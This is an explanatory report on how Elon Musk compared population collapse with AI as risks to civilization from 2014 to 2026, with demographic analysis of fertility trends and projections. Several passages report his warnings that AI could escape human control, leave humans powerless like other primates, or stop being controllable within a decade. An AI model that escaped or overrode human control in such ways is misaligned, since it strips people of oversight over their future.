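# Elon Musk's ranking of population collapse against AI as a risk to civilization

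## Musk's two warnings before he compared them

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began warning the public in 2014 about artificial intelligence that people cannot control. In 2017 he also began warning about birth rates too low to maintain the world's population. He made the two warnings separately at first, and developed the one about AI in far more detail. He began comparing the two dangers in 2019, and in 2022 he ranked low birth rates as the greater risk. By late 2024 he was calling AI the larger threat in the near term and "population collapse" the larger one in the long term. Population collapse is his phrase for a large fall in population caused by low birth rates; most demographers say "population decline".

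### Four terms

The *total fertility rate* is the average number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Statisticians calculate it by adding up one year's birth rates for women of each age. In the United States in 2020, there were 55.8 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, according to Inverse. Over thirty years, that rate comes to roughly 1.7 children per woman (30 × 0.0558). The world's total fertility rate was 4.7 in 1950 and 2.4 in 2017.

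*Replacement level* is the fertility rate at which each generation replaces itself without migration, about 2.1 in rich countries. It is slightly above 2 because slightly fewer than half of babies are girls, and some girls die before they can have children. Business Insider's *Elon Musk thinks the 'world's population is accelerating towards collapse'* (2024), whose text dates from July 2017, put the American rate at 1.87. At that rate, without migration, each generation of Americans would be about a tenth smaller than the one before (1.87 / 2.1 = 0.89).

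An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A machine that killed everyone would meet this definition, but a war that killed a tenth of humanity would not if the survivors could rebuild. Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2014) noted that research groups at Oxford and Cambridge were studying whether AI, robotics or nanotechnology could pose such a risk.

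Musk's usual phrase, *risk to civilization*, is looser than *existential risk*. As he uses it, it covers anything from economic decline to extinction. He does not consistently distinguish the two phrases. Speaking to one audience on one day in July 2017, he called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", as quoted in WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), and a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", as quoted by Inverse. The difference hardly matters for AI alone, since extinction would also end civilization. It matters much more when AI is ranked against birth rates, because the harms people associate with those range from underfunded pensions to human extinction.

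### The AI warnings, 2014 to 2018

Musk's warnings about artificial intelligence started mildly. In June 2014 he told the television channel CNBC that he wanted to "keep an eye on" the technology because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) recounted that he was by then an investor in Vicarious, a company that planned to build a machine able to think like a person.

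By August he had read *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about what may happen once machines are more intelligent than humans, and his warnings had become stronger. He recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, took this to mean that he feared AI more than nuclear war, which ignores the word "potentially". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, printed both this tweet and another from the same day that better explains the harm Musk had in mind. In it, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was looking increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating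 system. So he feared that humans would create their successor and then have no further role. The only remedy he offered was to be "super careful".

Musk's best-known remark about AI came on 24 October 2014, at a conference of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's aeronautics department. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he said, and he compared the people building it to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. He said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with the AI he had in mind. He was warning that people could unintentionally lose control of AI, even though its builders were confident they could prevent this.

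At the same event Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and the press repeated the phrase widely. In his full answer, though, he offered this as a guess, saying "it's probably that". He was also tentative about the remedy. In the fuller quotation that Live Science gave, he only leaned towards government oversight of AI, "maybe at the national and international level". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) reported this as a call for an international regulatory framework.

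In January 2015 Musk signed an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. The institute announced the letter on 11 January (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). Other signatories included Stephen Hawking, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and leading researchers such as Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The signatories mentioned "potential pitfalls" without naming one, dwelt on benefits such as ending disease and poverty, and asked for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want them to do. The possibility of losing control of a superintelligence came up only in an attached list of research topics. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the institute, had circulated the letter to find common ground between researchers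 who feared superintelligence and others who thought the press was exaggerating the danger, which probably explains the letter's mild tone.

Musk's money is better evidence of what he feared than his signature on a consensus text. Within days of the letter, he gave the institute $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial and said he agreed with the researchers who thought AI safety important, as Siegel (2015) reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. The title of The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) sensationalizes the gift. At this point Musk was paying other people to do technical research on AI safety.

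On 11 December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, a non-profit AI research company, and became its co-chair with Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Its backers, including Musk, committed $1 billion. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) held that human-level AI could do damage on a scale hard to imagine "if built or used incorrectly". The phrase covers both systems that don't do what their makers want and working systems that the wrong person controls. OpenAI's remedy was to have a leading laboratory without shareholders, whose researchers would publish their work and share any patents with the world. Musk, who thought many AIs were probably better than a few, told the journalist Steven Levy that month that "we want AI to be widespread", in an interview quoted in an essay on the Future of Life Institute's website.

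Spreading AI widely fits poorly with Musk's warning about the demon, because if nobody can control AI, giving it to everyone doesn't help. It does address the danger of a monopoly, which he was stressing by September 2016. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), he played down the idea that an AI would go off on its own "right off the bat". He worried more that somebody would use it badly, or that a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency would steal it from well-meaning owners. He also offered a speculative answer to the control problem. A fast enough connection between the brain and the computer would let people merge with AI, and if anyone who wanted the connection could have it, there would be no separate machine to fear, "because we are the AI, collectively".

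In July 2017 Musk returned to regulation at a meeting of more than thirty US governors in Rhode Island. He said that he had access to the most advanced AI and that people should be "really concerned" about it. When Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs, Musk replied that robots would "do everything better than us", then turned to the existential risk. Futurism's *Elon Musk* (2017) quotes his argument that AI was a rare case in which government had to regulate before the harm appeared, because by the time it reacted it would be too late.

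A year later he expected regulation to lose. In a 2018 interview for the news site's television programme, which the site summarised in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he described rule-making as "slow and linear" and the threat as exponential, and said that in such a contest the exponential side would quite likely win. He named several harms, of very different sizes:

- Humans could go the way of the other primates. When *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than its relatives, it pushed them into small habitats and zoos, and a digital intelligence well above ours might do the same to us.
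- Someone could build a swarm of assassin drones cheaply, out of a face-recognition chip, a small explosive charge and a standard drone. He said that this needed no new technology.
- AI could produce "incredibly effective propaganda" by watching how people react online and improving the message within milliseconds. He thought this perhaps a bigger danger than the drones.

Only the comparison with primates describes an existential risk in the strict sense, though not extinction. Gorillas still exist but have lost any say over their future, which fits the second half of the definition. Musk's remedy was again to merge with AI, and he now had a company working on it. Neuralink, his neuroscience firm, had about 85 engineers working towards a chip and "a bunch of tiny wires" in the skull. He thought this would take about a decade. He also had a political aim, to stop governments and large corporations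 from holding a monopoly on digital intelligence.

### The population tweet of July 2017

On 6 July 2017, nine days before he spoke to the governors, Musk wrote on Twitter, "The world's population is accelerating towards collapse, but few seem to notice or care." He was responding to a *New Scientist* article titled "The world in 2076: The population bomb has imploded" (Berenson, 2017, *Elon Musk Says the World's Population Is 'Accelerating Towards Collapse'*). The article was eight months old, but *New Scientist* had posted a link to it again that day (Futurism, 2017, *Musk's Warning*). The timing of his tweet therefore seems to owe more to that post than to any recent news about births.

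The article's central fact was that about half of the world's countries had fertility below replacement level. Berenson added that those countries' populations were therefore declining, which does not follow. American fertility was below the replacement level of 2.1, but the American population was still growing. Migration explains part of that growth, and demographic momentum explains another part. Demographic momentum is the delay, caused by a country's age structure, between a change in birth rates and a change in total population.

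"Collapse" was also a stronger word than the evidence supported. Business Insider described the same *New Scientist* article as a forecast of gradual decline, and objected that the United Nations still expected the world's population to be growing towards the end of the century. Musk may have meant that birth rates were falling faster and that the population would shrink later, but his single-sentence tweet does not make this clear.

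The Federalist's *Elon Musk Is Right* (2017) observed that most people saw the words "population" and "collapse" and assumed Musk was worried about overcrowding. Musk clarified in a short interview with CNN Money that he meant too many countries were failing to replace their populations. The Washington Examiner (2017) also took the interview to mean that the danger was too little population growth.

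Both pieces are opinion columns by writers who agreed with Musk, and they are easy to misread as accounts of his argument. The bankrupt pension system, the army short of recruits and the weakened nation attacked by its neighbours are the columnists' own examples. In the tweet, Musk gave no date, size or mechanism for the collapse. He proposed no remedy there, and neither columnist reports one from the interview. By July 2017 he had already publicly proposed four or five remedies for AI.

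The 2017 tweet looks like the start of Musk's warning about total population, but he had expressed a narrower and milder worry about births two years earlier. NDTV dates his interest in the subject to 2017, while The Quint's *No, Elon Musk, Population Decline Is Not the 'Worst Risk'* dates it to 2015. The earlier date probably rests on a biography of Musk from that year, which Marx (2023) quotes in *Why Silicon Valley is bringing eugenics back*: "if each successive generation of smart people has fewer kids, that's probably bad". This worry is about who has children, so it could apply even if the world's population were growing fast, and "probably bad" is much milder than a warning of collapse.

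### The position at the start of 2019

Musk had not yet published any comparison of the two dangers, but he had been putting AI first in more general terms for years. The clearest case is his meeting with the governors, where he called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", as Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*. Taken literally, that puts AI above falling birth rates, and he said it little more than a week after the population tweet.

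This is limited evidence, because he was asking politicians to regulate AI and did not bring up birth rates. He had also been using superlatives about AI since 2014, well before he said anything about world population. The 2016 interview is somewhat better evidence because he gave a list. Altman asked which five problems a 22-year-old should think about working on, and Musk answered in terms of what was most likely to affect the future of humanity. He said AI was "probably the single biggest item in the near term", genetics might be second, and the link between brain and computer came next. He stopped at three and did not mention birth rates. They were also not among the five subjects he remembered from his student days, which were space settlement, sustainable energy, the internet, genetics and AI. However, the question was about what to work on, and someone can think a danger is grave without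 choosing it as a problem to work on.

My best guess is that in 2018 Musk ranked AI as the greater risk, with falling birth rates some way behind, but I am inferring this from what he left out. He did not discuss the two side by side until an exchange in Shanghai in 2019.

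## How Musk's order of the two risks changed, 2019 to 2026

From 2019, Musk repeatedly called either population collapse or AI the biggest danger, but he is known to have compared the two directly only four times. In his other statements, he mentioned only one of them. Taken literally, calling population collapse "the biggest danger civilization faces" ranks it above AI, but someone who says this while talking about birth rates may not be thinking about AI.

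| Date | Setting | What he put first | Did he compare the two? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aug 2019 | Debate in Shanghai | Population collapse, if AI is benevolent | Only on that condition |
| Jul 2021 | Tweet | Population collapse, "potentially" | No |
| Dec 2021 | Wall Street Journal event | Nothing (birth rates are "one of the biggest risks") | No |
| Mar 2022 | Döpfner interview | Birth rates, with "might" | Yes, in a list of three |
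| Jun 2022 | Tweet | Birth rates | Yes, outright |
| Jul 2022 | Tweet | Birth rates, "by far" | No |
| Aug 2022 | Full Send podcast | Population collapse, "right now" | No, only with nuclear war |
| Feb 2023 | Summit in Dubai | Nothing (AI is a major risk) | No |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | AI, "potentially the most pressing" | No |
| Oct 2024 | Summit in Riyadh | AI in the near term, population collapse in the longer term | Yes, by time |
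| Jul–Oct 2026 | Two interviews and several posts | Nothing | No |

### Shanghai, August 2019

On 29 August 2019 Musk debated Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, for about half an hour at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Nobody asked Musk to rank the two risks. According to Quartz, Ma brought up births while they were arguing about whether AI would outsmart people. Ma said that China's 18 million babies a year were not enough, because human brains were the best resource on Earth. (Quartz put the actual number for 2018 at 15 million.) Musk agreed, though he had disagreed with Ma about nearly everything else.

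The lightly edited transcript in Bloomberg's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) includes the start of Musk's answer, which some other reports left out. "Assuming AI is fine, assuming there's a benevolent AI," he said, population collapse would be "the biggest problem the world will face in 20 years".

This ranking is conditional, because Musk was naming the biggest problem in a world where AI had already turned out well. He did not say what would come first if AI turned out badly, but setting AI aside before ranking anything suggests that he thought a bad AI would be worse. When Ma said in the same debate that street-smart people are never scared of AI, Musk replied that this was "like famous last words". So the Shanghai remark fits the order he seems to have held in 2018, with AI first. But he now put birth rates ahead of everything except possibly AI, whereas in 2016 he had not included them among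 the problems he named as most important for the future.

Bloomberg's news report on the debate, *The Time a Jet-Lagged Musk Made Alibaba's Jack Ma Sound Grounded*, also kept the condition, slightly shortened. Quartz and DW's *Population decline will hit China hard* (2019) omitted it. Quartz quoted Musk through his remark that overpopulation is "an outdated view", inserted "Musk said", and resumed the quotation at "I think the biggest problem". In Bloomberg's transcript, the condition comes between those two passages. DW broke the quotation in the same place eleven days later.

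Both outlets left Musk's quoted words unchanged but gave their readers an unconditional ranking. Quartz introduced the quotation by reporting that Musk thought the decline might well be the gravest problem facing us. In fairness to Quartz, Musk made the point twice in a row in its longer quotation, and he doesn't seem to have repeated the assumption the second time. But he surely meant it to apply to both sentences.

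### Birth rates move to first place, 2021 and 2022

Musk dropped the condition about AI when he returned to the subject in July 2021. "Population collapse is potentially the greatest risk to the future of civilization," he tweeted, as quoted by Hou (2021) in *Elon Musk believes ‘civilization will crumble’ if people don’t have more babies*. His only hedge was "potentially", which he had also used in 2014 when he compared AI with nuclear weapons. The tweet does not mention AI, so it ranks population collapse above AI only by implication.

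That December he used stronger language to make a weaker claim. At a Wall Street Journal event on 6 December he called the falling birth rate "one of the biggest risks to civilization", so AI or another risk could still be bigger. He also said that "if people don't have more children, civilization is going to crumble, mark my words". In a tweet on 18 January 2022, he wrote that people should be "much more worried about population collapse". He was comparing the danger with the attention it gets rather than with other dangers.

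Musk first listed AI and birth rates together in March 2022, when Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of the German publisher Axel Springer, asked him about his biggest fear. *Elon Musk reveals the three things that he think could end humanity* (Herbert, 2022) reports that Musk rephrased this as a question about existential threats and started with "the birthrate thing", which "might be the single biggest threat to the future of human civilization". He also named "artificial intelligence going wrong" and "religious extremism". This ranked the birth rate directly, though tentatively, above AI. Musk again used the two phrases interchangeably, answering a question about existential threats in terms of civilization.

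The outright ranking came three months later, in a tweet from June 2022 that Republic World's *Elon Musk ranks low birth rate first among his biggest worries* (2022) reproduced:

> It's a bigger risk than AI, so I'd put it at #1.

He offered one reason, that "if these trends continue, humanity will cease to exist". Of all his statements, this one most clearly supports the claim that Musk ranks population collapse above AI, because he names both dangers and puts one above the other without any condition. His use of "so" also suggests that ranking above AI was enough to put birth rates first, in which case AI presumably came second.

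Musk did not say in the tweet whether the bigger risk was more likely, would do more damage, or both. His reason concerned only the damage. By predicting that humanity would cease to exist, he described low birth rates as an existential risk in the strict sense, but he gave no date for this and no probability for either danger. When someone asked him for a solution, he replied only "have kids".

On 7 July 2022 Musk went further and called a collapsing birth rate "the biggest danger civilization faces by far". Hours earlier, Insider had reported that he had fathered twins with Shivon Zilis, an employee of Neuralink. In the same tweet, just before the line about the biggest danger, he joked that he was "doing my best to help the underpopulation crisis" (Hetzner, 2022, *Elon Musk responds to news he has secret twin babies*). There is some reason to discount the "by far", since he was defending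 his private life and a larger danger made a better defence. But he had said much the same thing a few weeks earlier without that motive.

In August the Nelk Boys, a group of pranksters who host the Full Send podcast, asked Musk what the biggest threat to mankind was "right now". "I say the biggest threat right now is population collapse," he answered, according to Young, in *Elon Musk says 'the biggest threat' mankind is currently facing*. They asked whether it outweighed threats such as nuclear war, and he said it did. Young does not mention AI. Musk's answer ranked population collapse as the biggest threat in the present, not only in the distant future, but two years later he gave that rank to AI.

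Within about a year, Musk had gone from "potentially" to "might be", then to no hedge, and finally to "by far". He grew more confident, but neither Herbert nor Republic World reports him giving any new reason to think AI had become less dangerous. He also told Döpfner that he still approached AI and robotics with "some trepidation".

### AI returns, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI, which Musk had left in 2018, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The OECD's *Elon Musk Warns of AI as a Major Threat to Civilization*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that he spoke at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2023, six months after the podcast. He warned that advanced systems such as ChatGPT posed significant risks to civilization and called for more caution and regulation. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which does not quote Musk, so it is poor evidence of how he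 ranked the two risks, but it does show that he was again warning large audiences about AI.

On 1 November 2023, Musk attended the world's first summit on AI safety, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. *Elon Musk: AI poses major threat to humanity* (Duncan, 2023) quoted him calling AI "one of the biggest threats" and reported that it was not clear to him that people could control something far more intelligent than they are. He then called it "potentially the most pressing" existential risk "if you look at the timescale and rate of advancement".

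"Most pressing" ranks risks by urgency, so a smaller danger can be more pressing than a larger one that is further off. Musk's reference to the timescale suggests that he meant it in that sense, and he could have said it while still holding the view in his June 2022 tweet. He did not mention birth rates, and he was speaking at a summit about AI, so the remark has the same weakness as his superlative to the governors in 2017. But it was the first time in this period that he explained how he was ranking AI, and a year later he used the same idea to cover both dangers in one answer.

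Musk gave that answer on 29 October 2024 at the Future Investment Initiative, a business summit in Riyadh, where he spoke by video about the future of AI with Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation. *Elon Musk: Mars by 2026, humanity's output eclipsed by AI in 2028* (New Atlas, 2024) published the main quotations with timestamps. About three minutes in, Musk called AI "a significant existential threat" and "probably the most significant near-term threat". About a minute later he said, "The longer term threat is global population collapse."

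In this version of the quotation, "the longer term threat" seems to rank population collapse first in the long term. The National's *'There is 20 per cent chance AI goes bad'* transcribed the same passage as "longer term than that is the global population collapse", which might mean only that the collapse comes later. The article also says Musk considered population decline "an even greater concern" over the longer term, but those are the reporter's words, and neither outlet quotes Musk as saying that one danger is greater than the other overall. The usual reading, that he ranked AI first in the near term and population collapse first in the long term, fits what he said, but his words don't show that he still ranked population collapse first overall.

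He had very different time spans in mind for the two risks. He expected AI to do anything a human can do "within the next year or two", and to match all humans combined by about 2028 or 2029. On population, he said that if the trend continued, "many countries" would have 5% or less of their present population after three generations. If AI destroyed civilization in the 2030s, the birth rate of the 2090s would not matter, so population collapse can only be the main long-term threat if AI goes well first. That is close to the assumption he had stated openly in Shanghai. His position in Riyadh looks to me more like a return to his 2019 view than a compromise between those of 2022 and 2023, although Musk did not connect Riyadh with 2019.

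This ranking conflicts with the one he gave in August 2022, when he considered population collapse the biggest threat "right now." He had since come to rank AI as the biggest immediate threat and population collapse as the longer-term one. He did not say in these reports that he had changed his mind.

### The 10 to 20% estimate

In Riyadh, Musk also said that AI was "most likely going to be great", but that there was a chance "that could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*). He added that the cup was 80% full, maybe 90%. At the time, his AI company, xAI, was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion.

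Musk did not define "goes bad" or say when it might happen. It could mean extinction, or it could mean a dictator with a monopoly on AI, which he had worried about in 2016. This made the Riyadh estimate hard to compare with his warnings about birth rates. He gave a probability that AI would go bad without saying how much harm it would do, whereas he described population collapse as countries shrinking by 95% without saying how likely that was.

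Early in 2025, Musk made his estimate of the AI risk more specific. On Joe Rogan's podcast he spoke of "only a 20% chance of annihilation", and he gave Senator Ted Cruz a similar figure for killer robots. His AI estimate now included how severe the outcome would be as well as how likely it was, and he still had no such estimate for population collapse.

In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed Elon Musk for ninety minutes at a Tesla factory in Texas. In a filmed extract, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), she reminded him that he had given "a 10 to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity" and asked whether he had changed his view. He replied that the risk was still "not zero". When she asked again whether he still believed the figure, he answered that in the long run we are all dead, and moved on to the heat death of the universe.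 She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds. He seems to have said that he would, but that nothing could be done about it.

In that exchange he neither repeated nor disputed the figure. CEOInterviews.AI, the website that transcribed the extract, nevertheless summarised him as maintaining a 10 to 20% chance that killer robots wipe out humanity. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) also reported that he maintained the 10 to 20% figure, under a headline in which he "accepts" a 20% chance of annihilation. Musk did give the 20% figure in early 2025, but in this exchange he committed himself only to a risk above zero, so I would not treat 20% as an estimate he confirmed in 2026.

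### Separate warnings in 2025 and 2026

The last direct comparison found is the one Musk made in Riyadh. He has given long interviews since then, and one could contain a passing comparison that the press did not report. In the statements the press did report, he talked about the two dangers separately, as he had before 2019.

Musk's mood about AI changed more than his forecast. By July 2025 he was saying that he would want to be around to see AI's arrival even if it turned out badly for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). A year later he told Beddoes that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten. With a gap in intelligence that large, he said, "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge". He had made nearly the same comparison in 2018 as a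 warning, but in 2026 he presented it alongside "an age of amazing abundance" and called his message one of optimism. He said he had decided to "look on the bright side" partly because he saw no way to stop AI's progress, and that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if one existed.

Musk's example of what could derail this abundance by 2036 was a global thermonuclear war. The Economist's article on the interview, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, doesn't mention birth rates, although it covers subjects as far from AI as civil war in Britain. This fits his Riyadh answer, in which he treated population collapse as a problem for later, but it is weak evidence because Beddoes mainly asked about AI.

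Musk continued to warn about population collapse. In December 2024, less than two months after Riyadh, he said that Singapore and many other countries were "going extinct". He commented on Singapore again in August 2026, after its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, announced more money and childcare leave for parents in response to a record-low total fertility rate of 0.87. Musk shared an X user's clip of Wong's speech with the comment "Humans are disappearing". AsiaOne's *Elon Musk weighs in again after warning Singapore was 'going extinct'* (2026) reported more than 7.5 million views within days. In another comment on Singapore's measures, which the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva carried in Russian, he wrote that if we stop having children there will be no more humanity. That would be true of any species that stopped reproducing, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks human extinction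 is.

Two months later he spoke about both dangers within a week. On 20 October his biographer, Walter Isaacson, released a podcast interview in which he asked how Musk now judged the threat from AI, after going from calling for a pause to building his own models. According to the edited Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk answered that the threat to human survival remained and that he had never denied it. He said no single person could stop the race, so he could either watch it or take part. The Russian news site Lenta.ru also led with his view that AI could be an existential threat. Neither outlet reported a new probability.

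In the same interview, he presented AI as a rescue from the American deficit. Allen (2026) reported in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* that Musk's time in government had convinced him the deficit could not be solved from within government, and that "AI and robots" would have to do it. If machines can do that much work, a shortage of workers is a less serious problem, and his recent posts on birth rates have indeed been about people and cultures vanishing. On 26 October, he replied to a post about countries whose fertility had fallen below even Japan's, writing that many cultures were dying out. The Russian state news agencies RIA Novosti and Sputnik reported the comment, and neither mentioned AI.

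## How low birth rates are supposed to lead to collapse

Musk usually talks about births in a sentence or two, and in none of his reported remarks does he set out the whole route from a low birth rate to the end of civilization. Pieced together, the remarks make an argument with five steps:

1. Fertility stays below replacement level.
2. Each generation is therefore smaller than the one before.
3. The workforce shrinks, and old people make up more of the population.
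4. Economies and cultures fail.
5. Eventually no people are left.

There is strong evidence for the early steps but little for the last two. This matters for Musk's ranking because the strict sense of "existential risk" clearly covers only the disappearance of humanity.

### Whether fertility stays low

More than two-thirds of people live in countries with fertility below replacement level, according to the Economics Observatory. In 2026 Musk endorsed a stronger claim by sharing a post from an X user called Vittorio, who wrote that this appeared to be the first year in which humanity as a whole fell below replacement. Musk commented, "I've been warning about this for years". The source for this exchange is *Elon Musk Sounds Alarm Over Global Population ‘Collapse’*, an article on the lifestyle website FODMAP Everyday.

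The post closely follows the abstract of *Terra Incognita* by the US-based economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026). In the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they call humanity "likely below replacement fertility" and add that even wars and pandemics never pushed fertility below replacement.

Whether world fertility falls below replacement level in 2026 depends on small differences in the figures. Replacement level is 2.1 births per woman in rich countries but about 2.2 for the world, because more children die in poor countries. Aris (2026) reported in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that the two economists think world fertility is now roughly at that level. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put world fertility at 2.3, and the UN's central projection is that it will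 fall below replacement level in about two decades.

Recent birth counts from 37 countries support the lower figure, as they total 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. But the UN's figures imply about 134 million births a year worldwide, so the shortfall is little more than 1% of the total and accounts for only part of the gap. For the lower figure to be right, the UN would have to be overestimating births in other countries too. Fernández-Villaverde had also given an earlier date, 2023, in an interview with Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. So the claim Musk endorsed is plausible, as long as the word "likely" stays in it.

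Musk's argument depends less on the exact year than on whether fertility recovers afterwards. The total fertility rate can mislead because it falls when women postpone having children and rises when they catch up, even if they end up with the same number. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) therefore looked at how many children women born in the same period had over their lives. Where these cohort birth rates had fallen low, they had not rebounded. They also concluded that policies to encourage births can change the annual figures a lot without much changing how many children women eventually have. In Singapore, even the annual rate fell, from 1.24 to 0.87 over a decade, before the government committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year.

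Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick reached a similar view by another method. They used fertility data for 236 countries since 1950 and separated the movement that all countries share from each country's own trend. The shared part peaked in 1978. The countries' own trends now push fertility down, with 219 of them negative and none levelling off. Fertility is falling fastest outside the rich world and among women with little money or schooling, whom forecasters had counted on to keep the average up.

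No standard explanation, such as housing costs or women's education, fits this pattern, so they conjecture that modern life itself makes a third child harder to have and childlessness easier. Because children come in whole numbers, small changes in behaviour can noticeably change the average. Suppose that of ten women, one has no children, two have one, five have two and two have three. They average 1.8. If instead two have none, three have one, five have two and nobody has three, the average is 1.3. Nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1, the average that keeps a population constant, and no couple aims for it.

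Musk's first step therefore has good support for the coming decades. Nobody has evidence about fertility several centuries from now.

### South Korea and the size of a generation

If fertility stays constant at *f* births per woman and nobody migrates, each generation is about *f*/2.1 times the size of the last. At a rate of 1.5, each generation is about 71% the size of the one before it. At South Korea's 2023 rate of 0.72, it is about 34%.

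Musk used almost this number in Riyadh in 2024. He said that at current birth rates South Korea would be left with about a third of its people, "perhaps much less", as quoted by Shin in *Elon Musk cites South Korea’s declining birthrate*. He gave no date, which matters because a generation can shrink by two-thirds long before the whole population does.

Suppose that a country has three living generations of 100 people each, that everyone lives to 90, and that fertility drops at once to 0.7:

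| Years from now | Children | Parents | Grandparents | Total | Share of original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100% |
| 30 | 33 | 100 | 100 | 233 | 78% |
| 60 | 11 | 33 | 100 | 144 | 48% |
| 90 | 4 | 11 | 33 | 48 | 16% |
| 120 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 16 | 5% |

After thirty years there are two-thirds fewer children, but the population is only 22% smaller, because the large older generations are still alive. This effect, called demographic momentum, would also delay a recovery. If fertility returned to 2.1 in year 30, the population would keep shrinking for another sixty years, until the last large generation had died.

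Official projections for South Korea are much like those in the table. In Statistics Korea's low estimate, with fertility at 0.82, the population falls by 42% in fifty years and 79% in a hundred. In its medium estimate, fertility recovers to 1.08 and the population falls by 63% by 2122, to 19 million. These estimates leave 21% and 37% of the population after a century, so Musk's "about a third" is a fair forecast for that date. Fernández-Villaverde also expects South Korea to lose 65 to 70% of its people, according to Deseret News (2024).

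Musk's figure for South Korea is more cautious than it sounds, because he was assuming that fertility would suddenly recover to 2.1, according to Asia Business Daily's *Musk*. One generation at 0.72 followed by a full recovery would indeed leave the country with about a third of its people. He made the same assumption for Europe, but his estimate that it would have less than half its present population is too low. Even at Italy's 2020 rate of 1.2, one generation of low fertility would leave 57%.

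His other claim in Riyadh, that many countries would fall to 5% or less within three generations, is much harder to defend. Each generation would have to be about 37% the size of the one before, which corresponds to a fertility rate of 0.77. South Korea, now at around 0.8, comes close. Singapore at 0.87 would keep 7%, and Japan at its 2020 rate of 1.3 would keep 24%. These percentages are for the size of a generation, and the table shows that the total population reaches 5% about thirty years later. Musk may have been assuming that fertility will keep falling, in which case more countries would reach 5%. Asia Business Daily reports the claim as being about the whole world's population, but Shin quotes him directly in English as saying "many countries". For the whole world to fall that far, fertility would have to drop to a third of its present level.

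Musk seems to have mixed up generations and populations again in October 2026, when he shared a chart of 14 countries at risk of shrinking by 90% or more within a century, including South Korea, Ukraine, Chile and Argentina. *Musk* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT, described the chart as showing total population. If that is right, the chart shows a larger fall for South Korea than Statistics Korea's low estimate does. A fertility rate of about 1.05 is low enough to shrink the size of a *generation* by 90% over a century, so the chart makes more sense as a forecast of births.

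### The twenty-year forecast

In Shanghai in 2019, Musk called population collapse the biggest problem the world would face in 20 years, or around 2039. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. These are the latest UN projections found, though the consultancy Wood Mackenzie had expected a new set in July 2026. The UN projects about 9 billion people in 2039, over a billion more than when Musk spoke. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, some thirty years earlier than the UN does, but they too expect the population to be growing still in 2039. Growth continues because of momentum, as the large generations born when fertility was higher are still having children and their own parents are mostly still alive.

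The forecast is more accurate for some countries. A quarter of the world's people already live in a country whose population has peaked, and China's population shrank by 3.4 million in 2025. But if Musk meant that world population would be falling by 2039, he was almost certainly wrong.

Most of his critics have concentrated on this point. The charity Population Matters went through his claims one at a time in *Elon Musk's population collapse claims reckless and flawed* (July 2022). The charity campaigns for a sustainable world population, so it has a stake in the question. It noted that no authoritative projection had the population peaking before 2050, and that even the lowest projections left about 6 billion people in 2100, as many as in 2000. Musk had warned that Japan would cease to exist, and the charity replied that the UN expected 74 million Japanese at the end of the century, more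 than the population of Britain today.

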